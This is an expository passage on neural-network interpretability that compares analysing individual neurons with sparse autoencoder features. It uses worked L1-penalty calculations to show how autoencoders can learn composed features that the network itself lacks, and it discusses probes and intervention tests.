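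Researchers disagree about whether to analyze neurons or learned features. If polysemantic neurons already give compact circuits, superposition alone does not justify replacing them with learned features, especially as autoencoders leave part of the activity unexplained. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 neurons most important for the choice of verb to reach a faithfulness above 80%, and they say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

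RelP also cannot show by itself whether a neuron needs all of its inputs. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the strict conjunction ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the graded sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) are both active, and a small change in either input changes both outputs by the same amount. RelP therefore assigns each input the same contribution in both cases.

### Combinations that the penalty favours

A sparse autoencoder has the opposite weakness, since it can produce a detector for a combination that the network itself does not detect. Suppose two units represent two features, A and B, each 0 or 1. When both are present, the activations are (1, 1). If the autoencoder uses one feature per unit, the L1 penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If it instead uses a third feature pointing halfway between the two, that feature needs a strength of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

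The autoencoder can compute that third feature exactly, because its encoder has the same weighted sums, biases and ReLUs as the network:

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A − B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(B − A) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| √2 × ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The last row is a strict conjunction, but the autoencoder computed it, and the layer itself contains only A and B. The layer's activations are the same as in the earlier case of cats, dogs and cars, where (1, 1) stood for a car. An autoencoder would learn the same three features from both layers, so we cannot tell from its features whether a layer holds three features in superposition or two that sometimes occur together.

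How often A and B occur together can help to separate the cases. If they are independent and each is present in 10% of images, they should coincide in 1%, and a much higher rate would suggest a common cause. But the combined feature lowers the penalty by 0.59λ every time both parts are present, even if they coincide only by chance.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tried to demonstrate the effect in a model with two hidden dimensions. A commenter on the post argued that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones, and one of its authors agreed that the autoencoder was therefore not really learning composed features there. The calculation above still shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it determines what an autoencoder learns from a real network.

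Probes have a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's sex, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons, which could look like superposition even though each neuron has its own clear meaning.

The penalty may also have helped to create the missing curve features. Suppose a curve's orientation is midway between the orientations that most excite two neurons, and the curve excites each at half strength. The penalty is 0.5λ + 0.5λ = λ if the autoencoder represents the curve with two separate features, but 0.71λ if it uses one direction between them. An autoencoder could therefore learn a feature for the gap even if the network had only the two neurons on either side. Raising the penalty on the double-curve neuron would likewise favour one feature for each common pattern of activity, whether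 or not later layers treat those patterns separately.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats learned features as hypotheses to test by intervention. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers, the images that most activate a feature can fail to explain it when the feature is not confined to one part of the image.

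Adding the combined direction to a layer is the same as adding A and B at once, so if the network then outputs "car", that could be the sum of two separate effects. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to add A alone, B alone and then both, and record a unit in the next layer each time. For the missing curve features, this would mean finding a circle unit in mixed4a that fires when both neighbouring curve neurons are active but not when only one is.
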